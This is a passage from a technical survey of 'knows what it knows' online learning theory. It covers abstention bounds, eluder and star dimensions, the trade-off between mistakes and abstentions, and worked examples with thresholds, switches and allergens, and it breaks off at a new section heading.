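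Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested their algorithm on 10,000 random points on a circle, with δ = 0.1 and ε between 0.15 and 1. The largest error stayed below ε, and the share of queried labels fell roughly as 1/ε², as expected from the theory. They found the algorithm "dramatically underconfident", since its actual errors were far smaller than ε and hardly changed as ε varied. For their remaining experiments they set ε to 1 and dropped the dependence on t, which reduced the number of queries but lost the guarantee.

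### Inputs that react to the learner

*Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2010) again allows the adversary to react and keeps the same kind of labels. Its algorithm computes a width θ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within θ of u·x in every round. It queries only if the estimate is no larger than θ in absolute value, because otherwise, if the bound holds, the estimate has the same sign as u·x, which determines the more likely label. The number of queries is at most of order d²·ln²(T/δ)/ε² plus the number of rounds in which |u·x| is at most ε.

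This target differs from KWIK's. If the adversary keeps showing an input with u·x = 0, the two labels are equally likely and the algorithm queries every time. A KWIK learner would eventually predict "about 0", correctly.

A KWIK learner could also use the width θ, by abstaining whenever θ exceeded ε. Dekel and colleagues show that the sum of θ² over the queried rounds is of order d²·ln²(T/δ), so θ can exceed ε on at most order d²·ln²(T/δ)/ε² of those rounds. This bound follows from their lemmas, though they do not state it as a theorem about KWIK, and it would improve considerably on n³/ε⁴. They suspect that their dependence on d can be improved.

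| Algorithm | Inputs | Required accuracy | Abstentions or queries, without logarithms | With n = d = 10 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strehl and Littman | may react to the learner | average label within ε | n³/ε⁴ | 10,000,000 |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | fixed in advance | average label within ε | d/ε² | 1,000 |
| Dekel and colleagues | may react to the learner | more likely label | d²/ε², plus the rounds with a nearly even label | 10,000, plus those rounds |

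The table omits large constants and logarithms, so only the ratios are very informative. All three algorithms also need the average label to be exactly linear in the input. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning can be substantially slower without an assumption of this kind.

### Combining noisy learners

A problem often breaks into parts that each have a KWIK learner. Li and colleagues give a rule for combining these learners when the parts are disjoint sets of inputs. The combined learner checks which set an input belongs to and passes it to the learner for that set. It abstains as many times as the separate learners do in total.

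Suppose the inputs are ten different coins, each with its own learner. If each learner had δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad estimate could be as high as 40%. By the union bound, giving each of k learners a failure probability of δ/k keeps the total failure probability to at most δ, and the combined bound on abstentions becomes B₁(ε, δ/k) + … + B_k(ε, δ/k). Each of the ten coins then requires 300 abstentions instead of 185, or 3,000 in all. With a thousand coins, each requires only 530, because the bound grows logarithmically in 1/δ.

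Balsubramani also mentions the case where every round poses all k subproblems at once, so the input is a list of k inputs and the output a list of k outputs. The combined learner passes each item to its own learner and abstains if any of them does. Whenever the combined learner abstains, at least one separate learner has abstained, so the same sum is an upper bound, though often a loose one. If all ten coins are tossed in every round, the learners gather data simultaneously and the combined learner abstains 300 times, not 3,000. The full sum is needed when an adversary can arrange for only one learner to be ignorant at a time.

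The union algorithm learns a target that belongs to one of several classes, but it drops a learner after one wrong prediction, so it must be changed to cope with noise. Suppose one learner puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and another at 0.4, and one of them is right. A dry day doesn't rule out either forecast. The combined learner can abstain whenever the two differ noticeably, observe the weather, and add up each learner's squared errors. If 0.4 is correct, the wrong learner's squared error is larger by (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 38 such days the wrong learner has the larger total with probability at least 95%, and the combined learner can drop it. If the forecasts differ by only 0.1, the same calculation gives 600 days.

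## Which hypothesis classes can be learned without a mistake

The learners in the last two sections were each built for a particular kind of problem, such as coins or linear functions. For any problem with two labels and no noise, a class has a KWIK bound if and only if it is finite. The bound can differ enormously even between classes of the same size. The learner abstains at most 20 times on one class of 1,048,576 rules, but may have to abstain 1,048,575 times on another class with the same number of rules.

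### The longest run of undetermined inputs

In the noise-free KWIK game, the learner abstains exactly when the input is in the disagreement region, where hypotheses consistent with the labels so far disagree. The KWIK bound of the class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs that each fall in this region when they arrive.

Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, defines the *eluder dimension* in a way that matches this description. It is the length of the longest sequence of labelled inputs in which the rules that fit the earlier inputs disagree on each new one. With two labels and no noise, the KWIK bound therefore equals the eluder dimension. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to analyse learners that choose among options and see only the payoff of the option they chose. It was not available to Li, Littman and Walsh, whose KWIK paper appeared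 in its journal version in 2011.

The extended Littlestone dimension of Zhang and Chaudhuri, written ELdim(H, k) for a learner allowed k mistakes, also equals this number when k = 0. They describe the environment's strategy as a tree. Each node is an input with one branch per label, and a dashed edge marks the branch the environment takes if the learner abstains. When k = 0, play follows only dashed edges, so only one path through the tree matters. Both branches at every node lead to rules in the class, so both labels were still possible there and the path is an eluder sequence. Conversely, any eluder sequence becomes such a tree if the other branch at each node ends in a rule consistent with the labels leading to it. The argument also holds when H is infinite.

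Hanneke also describes the eluder dimension as the largest number of steps in a chain of version spaces, each strictly inside the one before. Every abstention strictly shrinks the version space, so it is one step in such a chain. For the 1,024 thresholds, the longest chain drops one rule at each step.

### Only finite classes have a bound

For N rules the eluder dimension is at most N − 1, the bound for enumeration. Hanneke adds a lower bound of log₂ N. In the proof, the environment picks any input on which the surviving rules disagree and reveals the label that more of them give. Each round removes at most half of the rules, so the environment can continue for at least log₂ N rounds. If the class is infinite, at least one of the two labels always leaves infinitely many rules, so the environment can continue forever. Every infinite class with two labels therefore has an infinite eluder dimension.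 Hanneke remarks that this simple observation had apparently gone unnoticed.

A learner can abstain only finitely often even when the eluder dimension is infinite. One example is the class of thresholds on the positive integers, where rule j gives label 1 to the points below j. Only finitely many points have label 1, and once the learner sees a point with label 0, only finitely many rules remain, so it abstains finitely often in every run. But the environment can begin with a point far above the threshold and work its way down, forcing an abstention at each step, so no number fixed in advance caps the abstentions, as a KWIK bound must.

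This result does not apply to the noise-free linear functions of the earlier section, because Hanneke's proof needs a finite number of possible labels at each input and their outputs are real numbers. The learner abstains at most n times on them, even though there are infinitely many. Hanneke gives the constant functions as an example where the proof fails. There are infinitely many constants, but a single observation identifies the right one. A label of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so it cannot single out one function from infinitely many.

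Every class that a computer can store is finite, but a KWIK learner may still abstain too often to be useful. If thresholds between 0 and 1 have 32 binary digits, a KWIK learner may abstain more than four billion times, whereas halving makes at most 32 mistakes.

Both ends of the range from log₂ N to N − 1 occur. For the low end, suppose a lamp has 20 switches and lights up when an odd number of the switches in some secret subset are on. There are N = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets. The lamp's state is a linear function of the switch positions in arithmetic modulo 2, so the linear learner from the earlier section works without change. Twenty linearly independent switch settings determine the lamp's behaviour on all the others, so the learner abstains at most 20 times, which is log₂ N. Gene Li (not the Li of the KWIK paper), Foster and colleagues (2021) prove this bound for such *parity*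 functions in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*. They also show that writing these functions as a monotone function of a weighted sum of real-valued features would take at least 1,023 features, so a KWIK learner can need few abstentions even on a class that is far from linear in ordinary arithmetic.

At the high end, suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 switch settings lights the lamp. This is the class of single strings from Balsubramani's example, and a KWIK learner may have to abstain N − 1 times on it.

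### Exceptions and orderings

The lamp example, with its one special switch setting, contains a *star set*. A star set consists of a base rule and a set of inputs. For each of these inputs, some rule in the class differs from the base rule on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The *star number* of the class is the size of its largest star set. In the lamp example, the base rule can be any rule whose special setting lies outside the set, so the star number is 1,048,575. If the class contains one such rule for every natural number, plus the rule that labels everything 0, the star number is infinite, as *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) notes.

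The 1,024 thresholds have a star number of 2, because only the two points on either side of a base rule's threshold can change label on their own. Their 1,023 abstentions come from a different structure, which the *threshold dimension* measures. This dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for every position, some rule agrees with the base rule on all earlier inputs and differs from it on that input and all later ones. For the thresholds, the base rule labels every point 1, and the sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,023.

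Li, Foster and colleagues proved that, with two labels, every long eluder sequence contains one of these two structures. If S is the star number, T the threshold dimension and E the eluder dimension, then

max(S, T) ≤ E ≤ 4^max(S, T).

The proof applies Ramsey's theorem to an eluder sequence. Each input xᵢ has a witness, a rule that agrees with the base rule on all earlier inputs, differs from it on xᵢ, and may do either on later inputs. The proof represents each input as a point and joins every two points with a line. The line from xᵢ to a later input xⱼ is red if the witness for xᵢ agrees with the base rule on xⱼ, and blue if it differs. A group of points joined only by red lines is a star set, and a group joined only by blue lines is a threshold sequence. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a large enough set of points contains a group of any desired size joined by lines of one colour. Any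 six points include three joined this way, so any eluder sequence of length six contains a star set or a threshold sequence of length three.

The inequality implies that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension both are. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis, restates the result for policies, which are rules that map an agent's situation to an action. For classes with two labels, Hanneke's theorem has since reduced the question of finiteness to whether the class is finite. The inequality is still useful for finite classes, since it identifies what makes a large KWIK bound large. But it is a weak guide to size, because an eluder dimension of 1,048,576 guarantees only that the star number or the threshold dimension is at least 10. Li, Foster and colleagues use randomly constructed classes to show that such an exponential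 gap does occur.

Hanneke shows that if the learner could choose the inputs itself and ask for their labels, it could identify the target with at most S·L questions, where L is the Littlestone dimension. For the 1,024 thresholds this bound is 2 × 10 = 20, and binary search needs only ten. The 1,023 abstentions arise because the environment chooses the order of the inputs. A learner looking for one special switch setting, however, would gain almost nothing from choosing its questions, because each dark setting still rules out only itself.

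By the same argument, S·L is at least log₂ N, so no infinite class has both a finite star number and a finite Littlestone dimension. An infinite class that can be learned with a bounded number of mistakes therefore contains arbitrarily large star sets.

### A machine with twenty switches

Li, Littman and Walsh already knew that *conjunctions*, rules of the form "A and not B and C", are easy to learn if the learner is allowed to make mistakes and hard otherwise. For example, a machine might start only if certain switches are on and certain others are off, while the remaining switches don't matter. With 20 switches there are 3²⁰ such rules, plus one for a machine that never starts, which makes 3,486,784,402.

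A learner that is allowed mistakes begins with a list of all 40 possible requirements, "on" and "off" for each switch, and predicts that the machine will start only if the setting meets every requirement still on the list. No setting can meet them all at first, because the list contains both "on" and "off" for each switch, so the learner predicts "no start" until the machine starts for the first time. It then deletes the 20 requirements that this setting violates. The true requirements always stay on the list, so the learner never wrongly predicts a start. Every later mistake is therefore also an unexpected start, and the learner deletes at least one more requirement after each. It makes at most 21 mistakes, or n + 1 with n switches.

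A KWIK learner may have to abstain on all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings of the switches. The environment can show one setting after another on which the machine doesn't start. The learner can't predict the outcome of each new setting, because it may be the only one that works. When only two settings remain, differing in a single switch, the environment shows one of them and the machine starts. The learner still can't predict the outcome of the last setting, because that switch may or may not matter.

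Rules that require only that certain switches be on are hardly easier to learn. There are 2²⁰ of them, as many as there are parities on 20 switches. The environment shows the settings in order of how many switches are on, starting with none, and the machine fails to start each time. Each failure eliminates only one more rule, the one that requires exactly the switches that are on, so the learner abstains 1,048,575 times. The guesser with its list of requirements makes at most 20 mistakes on this class.

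The difference arises because the guesser predicts failures correctly from the start and learns only from its wrong predictions, while the KWIK learner cannot predict a failure until it has excluded every rule under which the machine would start. The failures the KWIK learner sees exclude very few of those rules.

### Half-spaces

A *half-space* rule gives label 1 to all points on one side of a flat boundary and 0 to the rest. Many practical classifiers use such rules. The VC dimension of half-spaces in p-dimensional space is only p + 1, but their star number is infinite in two or more dimensions. Hanneke's example uses points on a circle in the plane, where the boundary is a straight line. A line can separate any one of the points from all the others, so if the base rule labels everything 0, any number of these points form a star set. Half-spaces also include the thresholds, so their threshold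 dimension and Littlestone dimension are infinite.

Linear classifiers can require many abstentions even when the inputs are restricted to finitely many points, so that the class is finite. With 1,000 points on a circle, a line can separate any run of neighbouring points from the rest, which gives 999,002 different rules. The halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes on this class, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain on every point, so the KWIK bound is 1,000.

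The table lists the classes discussed so far.

| Class | Number of rules | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class | N | at most log₂ N | at most log₂ N | between log₂ N and N − 1 |
| Parities on 20 switches | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One special setting of 20 switches | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Thresholds on 1,023 points | 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
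| Conjunctions on 20 switches | 3,486,784,402 | 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| Half-planes on 1,000 points of a circle | 999,002 | 3 | at most 19 | 1,000 |
| Half-spaces in p ≥ 2 dimensions | infinite | p + 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Linear functions of n numbers, real outputs, no noise | infinite | not defined | n | n |

Neither the VC dimension nor the Littlestone dimension predicts the KWIK bounds in the last column. The class with one special setting has the smallest possible value of both dimensions but almost the largest possible KWIK bound, while parities have a much higher VC dimension and need only 20 abstentions. A learner allowed one mistake on the class with one special setting would never need to abstain, which is the idea behind the mistake budgets in the next section.

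### When the inputs are random

The KWIK bound assumes that an adversary chooses the inputs. If the inputs are instead independent draws from one distribution and the star number is finite, a learner can say "I don't know" much less often and still never make a mistake.

Suppose we have t random inputs with their true labels, and we hide the label of one. If the other t − 1 labels do not determine it, some rule agrees with the target on all the other inputs but differs on this one. The inputs for which this happens form a star set around the target, so there are at most S of them. The newest input is equally likely to be any of the t, so the learner has to abstain on it with probability at most S/t. Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions is at most about S·(1 + ln T).

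For thresholds, the star number S is 2 even if the points can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains at most about 29 times on average. In the KWIK model, the number of abstentions for the same class has no bound. Hanneke reviews several proofs of a similar bound that holds with high probability, and shows that some distributions attain it up to a constant factor, so the star number is the right measure for random inputs.

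With an infinite star number, random inputs may not help at all. Suppose the hypotheses are half-planes, the inputs are random points on a circle, and the true rule labels all of them 0. Each new point is almost certainly different from every earlier one, and a line can separate it from all of them, so a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain in every round, even though always answering 0 would be correct. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, so they are easy to learn from random inputs if a few mistakes are allowed. The guarantees for mixed streams, which depend on the VC dimension, also allow some mistakes.

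### Real outputs and neural networks

For real-valued functions, the definition of the eluder dimension needs a tolerance ε. In the version used by Hanneke and by Li, Foster and colleagues, an input counts as undetermined if some function in the class differs from the target by more than ε there, even though its squared differences from the target on all earlier inputs sum to at most ε². The definition requires only approximate agreement on past inputs because it is meant for noisy data, where small differences can't be detected.

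The eluder dimension no longer equals the noise-free KWIK bound. For linear functions of d numbers, with a weight vector of length at most R and inputs of length at most 1, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(R/ε), whereas a KWIK learner with exact observations needs only d abstentions.

The division into star sets and threshold sequences also fails under a natural definition of the threshold dimension with a tolerance. Li, Foster and colleagues found a counterexample in which each witness differs from the target by ε on its own input and by 0.99ε on all later ones. The eluder dimension can then be arbitrarily large, while the star number is 2 and the threshold dimension is 1, because the later differences are slightly too small for a threshold sequence and too large for a star set.

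They left open what determines whether the eluder dimension is finite in this setting. Hanneke answered this in 2024 for functions with outputs between 0 and 1. He counts how many functions it takes to *cover* the class, so that every function in the class stays within a given distance of one of them on all inputs at once. If no finite number is enough at distance ε, the eluder dimension at tolerance ε is infinite. If M functions are enough at distance ε/4, the eluder dimension is at most 4M.

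A finite cover can still be enormous, and this happens even with the simplest neural networks. A *ReLU* unit, a standard component of such networks, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues consider a single unit with d inputs whose weights and constant together form a vector of length at most R. They prove that its eluder dimension is at least

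(R/4ε)^(d/2)

for any ε below R/4. Dong, Yang and Ma proved the same result independently. With ten inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 25⁵ = 9,765,625. For a linear function with the same numbers, d·ln(R/ε) is about 46.

The proof constructs a large star set using many directions from the centre of a sphere, no two of them too close together. For each direction, some choice of weights and constant makes the unit output ε in that direction and 0 in all the other chosen directions. If the target is 0 everywhere, seeing 0 in all but one of these directions therefore doesn't rule out an output of ε in the last. The number of directions that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with d.

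The same construction gives a lower bound for KWIK learners, even without noise. If the possible exceptional value is slightly above 2ε, no prediction is within ε of both it and 0, so the learner has to abstain. It abstains in about (R/8ε)^(d/2) directions, or roughly 305,000 in the example with ten inputs.

ReLU functions are hard to learn in this setting because their flat part allows a unit to output zero on almost every input. If the slope of the function that a unit applies to its weighted sum always lies between μ > 0 and L, the eluder dimension is at most of order d·(L/μ)²·log(RL/ε), a result that goes back to Russo and Van Roy. A "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a tenth instead of setting them to zero, has L/μ = 10, so its bound is about 100 times the bound for a linear function. Li, Foster and colleagues did not know whether the factor (L/μ)² is necessary.

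This upper bound covers a single unit and does not extend to networks with several layers. The lower bound on eluder dimension also holds for any class of networks that includes these single ReLU units, because adding functions to a class cannot shorten its longest eluder sequence.

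## Allowing a few mistakes to save many abstentions

The lamp with one special switch setting shows how many abstentions a single permitted mistake can save. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) asked how few abstentions a learner needs on other classes if it may make up to k mistakes. Their model becomes KWIK when k = 0 and Littlestone's mistake-bound model when the learner may never abstain.

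In the new model, the learner sees the true label after every round. A KWIK learner doesn't need the labels that follow its predictions, because those predictions must be right. If a learner that may be wrong saw no label after a prediction, it could answer "dark" to the special setting again and again without finding out its mistake, and there would be no limit on its number of mistakes.

### When to risk a prediction

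The algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues counts how many surviving rules give each label to the new input. If both groups are large, the learner abstains, because the true label will eliminate many rules whichever it is. Otherwise it predicts the label of the larger group. A wrong prediction uses up one of the allowed mistakes but leaves only the smaller group of rules.

Suppose the class has a million rules and the learner may make two mistakes. It first abstains whenever the smaller group has more than 10,000 rules. Each abstention eliminates more than 10,000 rules, so the learner abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 10,000 rules, and the learner lowers its threshold to 100. It then abstains at most 100 more times before its second mistake, which leaves at most 100 rules. After that it uses enumeration, which abstains at most 99 times. In total,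 the learner abstains fewer than 300 times.

For k mistakes, the first threshold is |H|^(k/(k+1)), and the same argument, repeated after each mistake, gives at most

(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. For a million rules, that is 2,000 abstentions with one mistake, 300 with two and 60 with five. With no mistakes, the formula gives 1,000,000, and the sharper bound for enumeration is 999,999. Most of the saving comes from the first mistake.

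The formula is less useful for large k. For a million rules, its value never falls below about 38, but the halving algorithm never abstains and makes at most 19 mistakes on a class of that size.

### Two eggs and 1,024 thresholds

Sayedi and colleagues connect the problem to a puzzle. You have two identical eggs and a building with n floors, and you want to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. You may break both eggs. With one egg, you would have to try the floors one by one from the bottom. With two, you can skip floors with the first egg and, when it breaks, search the skipped floors with the second. The best strategy takes about √(2n) drops.

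A learner allowed k mistakes resembles a player with k + 1 eggs in the egg-dropping puzzle. An abstention eliminates a group of rules, as an egg that survives eliminates the floors below. A mistake leaves a short range to search, as a broken egg does. The best player makes each jump one floor shorter than the last, because each drop leaves one fewer drop for the search after a break. A learner allowed one mistake can adjust its threshold in the same way, which reduces its bound from 2√|H| to √(2|H|) abstentions.

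The 1,024 thresholds illustrate this. Let g(m) be the largest number of surviving rules that a learner allowed one more mistake can handle with at most m mistakes and abstentions in total. With m = 0 the learner must already know the target, so g(0) = 1. For larger m, suppose the next input splits the surviving rules into two groups.

- If the smaller group has at most m rules, the learner predicts the label of the larger group. A correct prediction costs nothing. A wrong one leaves at most m rules, for which enumeration needs at most m − 1 abstentions.
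- If the smaller group has more than m rules, the learner abstains. It can handle what is left if the larger group has at most g(m − 1) rules.

In the second case the larger group is biggest when the smaller one has exactly m + 1 rules, so

g(m) = g(m − 1) + m + 1 = 1 + 2 + … + (m + 1) = (m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

This gives g(43) = 990 and g(44) = 1,035, so a class of 1,024 rules needs at most 44 mistakes and abstentions in total. With this strategy, at most 43 of them are abstentions, because once m has fallen to 1 there are at most three rules left, and the smaller group can have only one rule. The argument uses only the number of rules, so it holds for every class of 1,024 rules.

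For thresholds, the environment can force all 44. It starts with point 44, to which 44 rules give label 0 and 980 give label 1. If the learner predicts 1, the environment reveals 0 and can then force 43 abstentions with the remaining 44 rules. Each time the learner abstains, the environment reveals 1 and moves on, first to point 87, then to point 129, with each step one shorter than the last. If the learner predicts 0, the environment reveals 1, which is worse for the learner because 980 rules remain and it has no mistakes left.

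### The extended Littlestone dimension

Counting the rules gives the exact answer for thresholds but overstates the difficulty of other classes, such as the lamp with one special setting. Zhang and Chaudhuri found the exact optimum for every class by extending Littlestone's mistake tree.

The previous section used their *extended mistake tree* only for k = 0, where the environment follows only dashed edges. In general, two solid edges, one per label, lead from each input to its two children, and a dashed edge leads to one of them. Each leaf is a rule in H that agrees with all the labels on the path to it. If the learner predicts, the environment declares the prediction wrong and follows the solid edge for the other label. If the learner abstains, the environment follows the dashed edge. The learner therefore makes a mistake or abstains at every step.

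Zhang and Chaudhuri call a tree (k, m)-difficult if every root-to-leaf path with at most k solid edges has at least m steps. The *extended Littlestone dimension* ELdim(H, k) is the largest m for which H has a (k, m)-difficult tree, or infinity if no largest m exists. It counts mistakes and abstentions together.

The best tree depends on k. With four thresholds on points 1 to 3, the best plan against a learner that may not err is to show the points in order and reveal label 1 each time, which forces three abstentions. This plan works poorly against a learner allowed one mistake, because the learner can predict 1 on the first point, and a wrong prediction leaves only rule 1. The environment does better by starting with point 2, which splits the rules evenly and forces two rounds in which the learner errs or abstains. So ELdim is 3 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1.

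One half of the optimality proof follows from the definition. A deterministic learner that never makes more than k mistakes follows a path with at most k solid edges, so a (k, m)-difficult tree forces it through at least m rounds. The rule at the leaf agrees with every label the environment revealed, so the realizable assumption holds.

The other half needs a recursive formula. With V the current version space and V(x, y) the part of it that gives label y to x, as before, write E(V, k) for ELdim(V, k). Then, for k ≥ 1,

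E(V, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min { E(V(x, y), k), E(V(x, 1 − y), k − 1) },

where x ranges over the disagreement region, and the value is 0 if that region is empty. The environment picks an input x and the label y that it would reveal after an abstention. The learner can abstain, which leaves V(x, y) and all k mistakes, or predict y, which the environment declares wrong. It has no reason to predict 1 − y, since that would also leave V(x, y) but with one mistake fewer. For k = 0 only the first option exists, and the formula becomes the one for the KWIK game.

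Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm, SOA.DK, works as follows:

1. If all the rules in the version space agree on the input, it predicts their common label. (The pseudocode in the 2016 version has this condition reversed, so that the algorithm would predict this way on inputs inside the disagreement region.)
2. If the rules disagree and no mistakes are left, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it computes the dimension that would remain after a wrong prediction of 0, after a wrong prediction of 1, and after an abstention with the worse of the two labels. It chooses the reply with the smallest result.

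Every mistake or abstention then lowers the dimension by at least one. Suppose instead that E(V, k) = m and that the dimension could still be m or more after the reply the algorithm chose. The algorithm chose the reply with the smallest of the three numbers, so all three are at least m. It follows that some label y has E(V(x, y), k) ≥ m, from the number for abstaining, and that E(V(x, 1 − y), k − 1) ≥ m, from the numbers for predicting. By the recursive formula, E(V, k) is then at least m + 1, which is a contradiction. The algorithm therefore makes at most ELdim(H, k) mistakes and abstentions in total, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

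The recursive formula also limits how large the dimension can be. The two parts of the version space have no rules in common, so a (k, m)-difficult tree needs at least as many rules as a (k, m − 1)-difficult tree and a (k − 1, m − 1)-difficult tree together. This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and it implies that the class must contain at least

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, k + 1)

rules, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million rules, this gives at most 1,413 mistakes and abstentions for k = 1, 181 for k = 2 and 31 for k = 5, well below the earlier 2,000, 300 and 60. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that thresholds attain the limit for every k, which gives these values for the 1,024 thresholds:

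| Mistakes allowed (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELdim | 1,023 | 44 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

A learner can always guess instead of abstaining, so the worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions can never fall below the Littlestone dimension, which is 10 here. A learner allowed five mistakes can reach that minimum, so it can halve its worst-case number of mistakes, from ten to five, without increasing the total.

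The table also shows how bad a mistake must be before it is worth ruling out altogether. Suppose one mistake counts as much as w abstentions. The guaranteed total loss, measured in abstentions, is 1,023 with no mistakes allowed, 43 + w with one and 16 + 2w with two. Allowing one mistake is better than allowing none if w is below 980, and allowing two is better than allowing one only if w is below 27. If w is infinite, the mistake budget must be zero. Similarly, Cortes and colleagues note that their model, which assigns a loss to each abstention, includes KWIK as the case where a mistake has infinite loss, if the learner sees every label.

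The dimension is also defined for infinite classes, where allowing one more mistake can change it from infinite to finite. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs and at most three of them have label 1. A learner that may make three mistakes can answer 0 to every new input and never abstain. If it may make only two, the environment can use up both, and because one more input may still have label 1, the learner must abstain on every new input from then on. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that when at most l inputs have label 1, the dimension is infinite for k < l and equal to l for k ≥ l.

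If a learner may abstain, it can learn some infinite classes with far fewer mistakes than their Littlestone dimension. Suppose five particular inputs can have any labels and at most one of infinitely many others has label 1. The Littlestone dimension is 6, but a learner makes at most one mistake if it abstains the first time it sees each of the five, repeats any label it has already seen, and answers 0 on all other inputs.

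### Finding the harmful ingredients

Both algorithms are impractical for large classes because the first has to count the surviving rules and the second has to compute the dimension of sets of rules. Sayedi and colleagues therefore looked for faster algorithms for particular classes.

One of these is the class of *monotone disjunctions*, in which the label is 1 if at least one of certain variables is on. For example, a person may be allergic to an unknown subset of n ingredients and react to any meal that contains any of them. This is the same problem as the earlier machine that starts only if certain switches are on, with an ingredient in the meal corresponding to a switch that is off and a reaction to a failure to start. The same bounds therefore apply. A KWIK learner may abstain up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, while a learner that never abstains can keep its mistakes to at most n.

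The first algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues sorts the ingredients into harmful, harmless and undecided. If a meal contains a harmful ingredient, it predicts a reaction, and if all the ingredients are harmless, it predicts none. Otherwise, if exactly one ingredient is undecided, it abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If two or more are undecided, it predicts a reaction, and if that is a mistake, all of them are harmless. The learner makes M ≤ n/2 mistakes and at most n − 2M abstentions. Even if the penalty for an abstention were almost as large as for a mistake, its worst-case total penalty would be lower than that of the learner that never abstains, which can make n mistakes.

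The second algorithm makes fewer mistakes by using partial information. When a meal with two undecided ingredients causes a reaction, the learner cannot tell which one caused it, so it stores them as a pair with at least one harmful member. It only risks a prediction if a mistake would settle at least three ingredients. For example, if a meal containing one member of a pair and another undecided ingredient turns out to be harmless, both of these ingredients are harmless and the other member of the pair must be harmful. The learner makes M ≤ n/3 mistakes and at most 3n/2 − 3M abstentions.

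Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, extended this approach to make at most εn mistakes, for any constant ε > 0, with a number of abstentions proportional to n. Their learner stores larger sets that each contain at least one harmful ingredient, and looks for groups of ingredients that occur in many of these sets. If a meal contains such a group, the learner predicts a reaction. If the prediction is wrong, the learner can remove the group from all those sets, leaving many smaller sets that each still contain a harmful ingredient.

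The constant factor in the number of abstentions is enormous, however. *The "Knows What It Knows" Learning Model and Extensions* (Flemotomos, 2018) gives a bound on the order of k^(4^(k+1))·n abstentions when n/k mistakes are allowed. For k = 4, the factor multiplying n has more than 600 digits, so the guarantee is of little use unless n is in the thousands.

A second algorithm by Demaine and Zadimoghaddam makes on the order of n·log log n / log n mistakes and n²·log log n abstentions, and takes roughly n³ time per answer. They also proved that any learner that makes substantially fewer than n/log n mistakes must abstain more than polynomially many times in n, no matter how much computing time it has. With 1,000 ingredients, n/log₂ n is about 100, so, ignoring constants, a polynomial number of abstentions can reduce the 1,000 possible mistakes to the order of 100, but not to a handful.

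### Linear separators with a margin

Half-spaces have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Sayedi and colleagues exclude such inputs by assuming a *margin*. Every input x has length 1, and some weight vector w of length 1 satisfies w · x ≥ γ whenever the label is 1 and w · x ≤ −γ whenever it is 0.

There are infinitely many weight vectors, so the learner compares volumes instead of counting rules. The vectors that fit the labels so far form a region in d-dimensional space, and each new input cuts it in two. The learner predicts if one part is only a small fraction of the region and abstains otherwise. Computing these volumes exactly is intractable, but the learner can estimate them by drawing random points from the region and counting how many fall on each side. With this sampling, the cap of k mistakes holds only with high probability.

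The region cannot shrink to nothing, because every vector whose coordinates are all within γ/√d of those of w also labels every input correctly. The ratio of the initial volume to the smallest possible one is at most

R = (1 + √d/γ)^d,

and the learner needs of order R^(1/k)·log R abstentions. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, a learner that never abstains makes about log₂ R ≈ 50 mistakes. Leaving out constant factors, the number of abstentions is about 140 if the learner may make 25 mistakes and about 1,100 if it may make ten.

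### Answers that name several labels

When there are more than two labels, a learner can also abstain partially by naming a set of possible labels. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies this kind of answer for rules that can allow several labels for one input, as the laws of physics limit where a car can go next without determining what the driver will do. An answer is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true rule forbids. With only two labels, naming both amounts to abstaining, and it counts as a mistake only if the true rule allows just one. If some rule in the class is right and the number of labels is finite, Kosoy shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the class. It is constant if a version of the Littlestone dimension adapted to set-valued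 answers is finite. If that dimension is infinite, the number grows like √N when the ordinary Littlestone dimension, with each set treated as a single label, is finite, and like N otherwise. The √N rate does not occur in ordinary online learning with a finite set of labels. It arises here because a learner whose answer includes a forbidden label may see a label consistent with that answer and never discover the mistake. The same three rates occur in apple tasting, where the learner also gets no feedback on some of its answers, and Kosoy proves that every apple-tasting problem translates into one of these problems with the same mistake bound.

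## When no hypothesis in the class is exactly right

All the guarantees for two labels so far assume that some rule in H labels every input correctly. If no rule does, a KWIK learner can settle on a wrong rule, stop abstaining and repeat the same errors forever.

### A shelf with one exception

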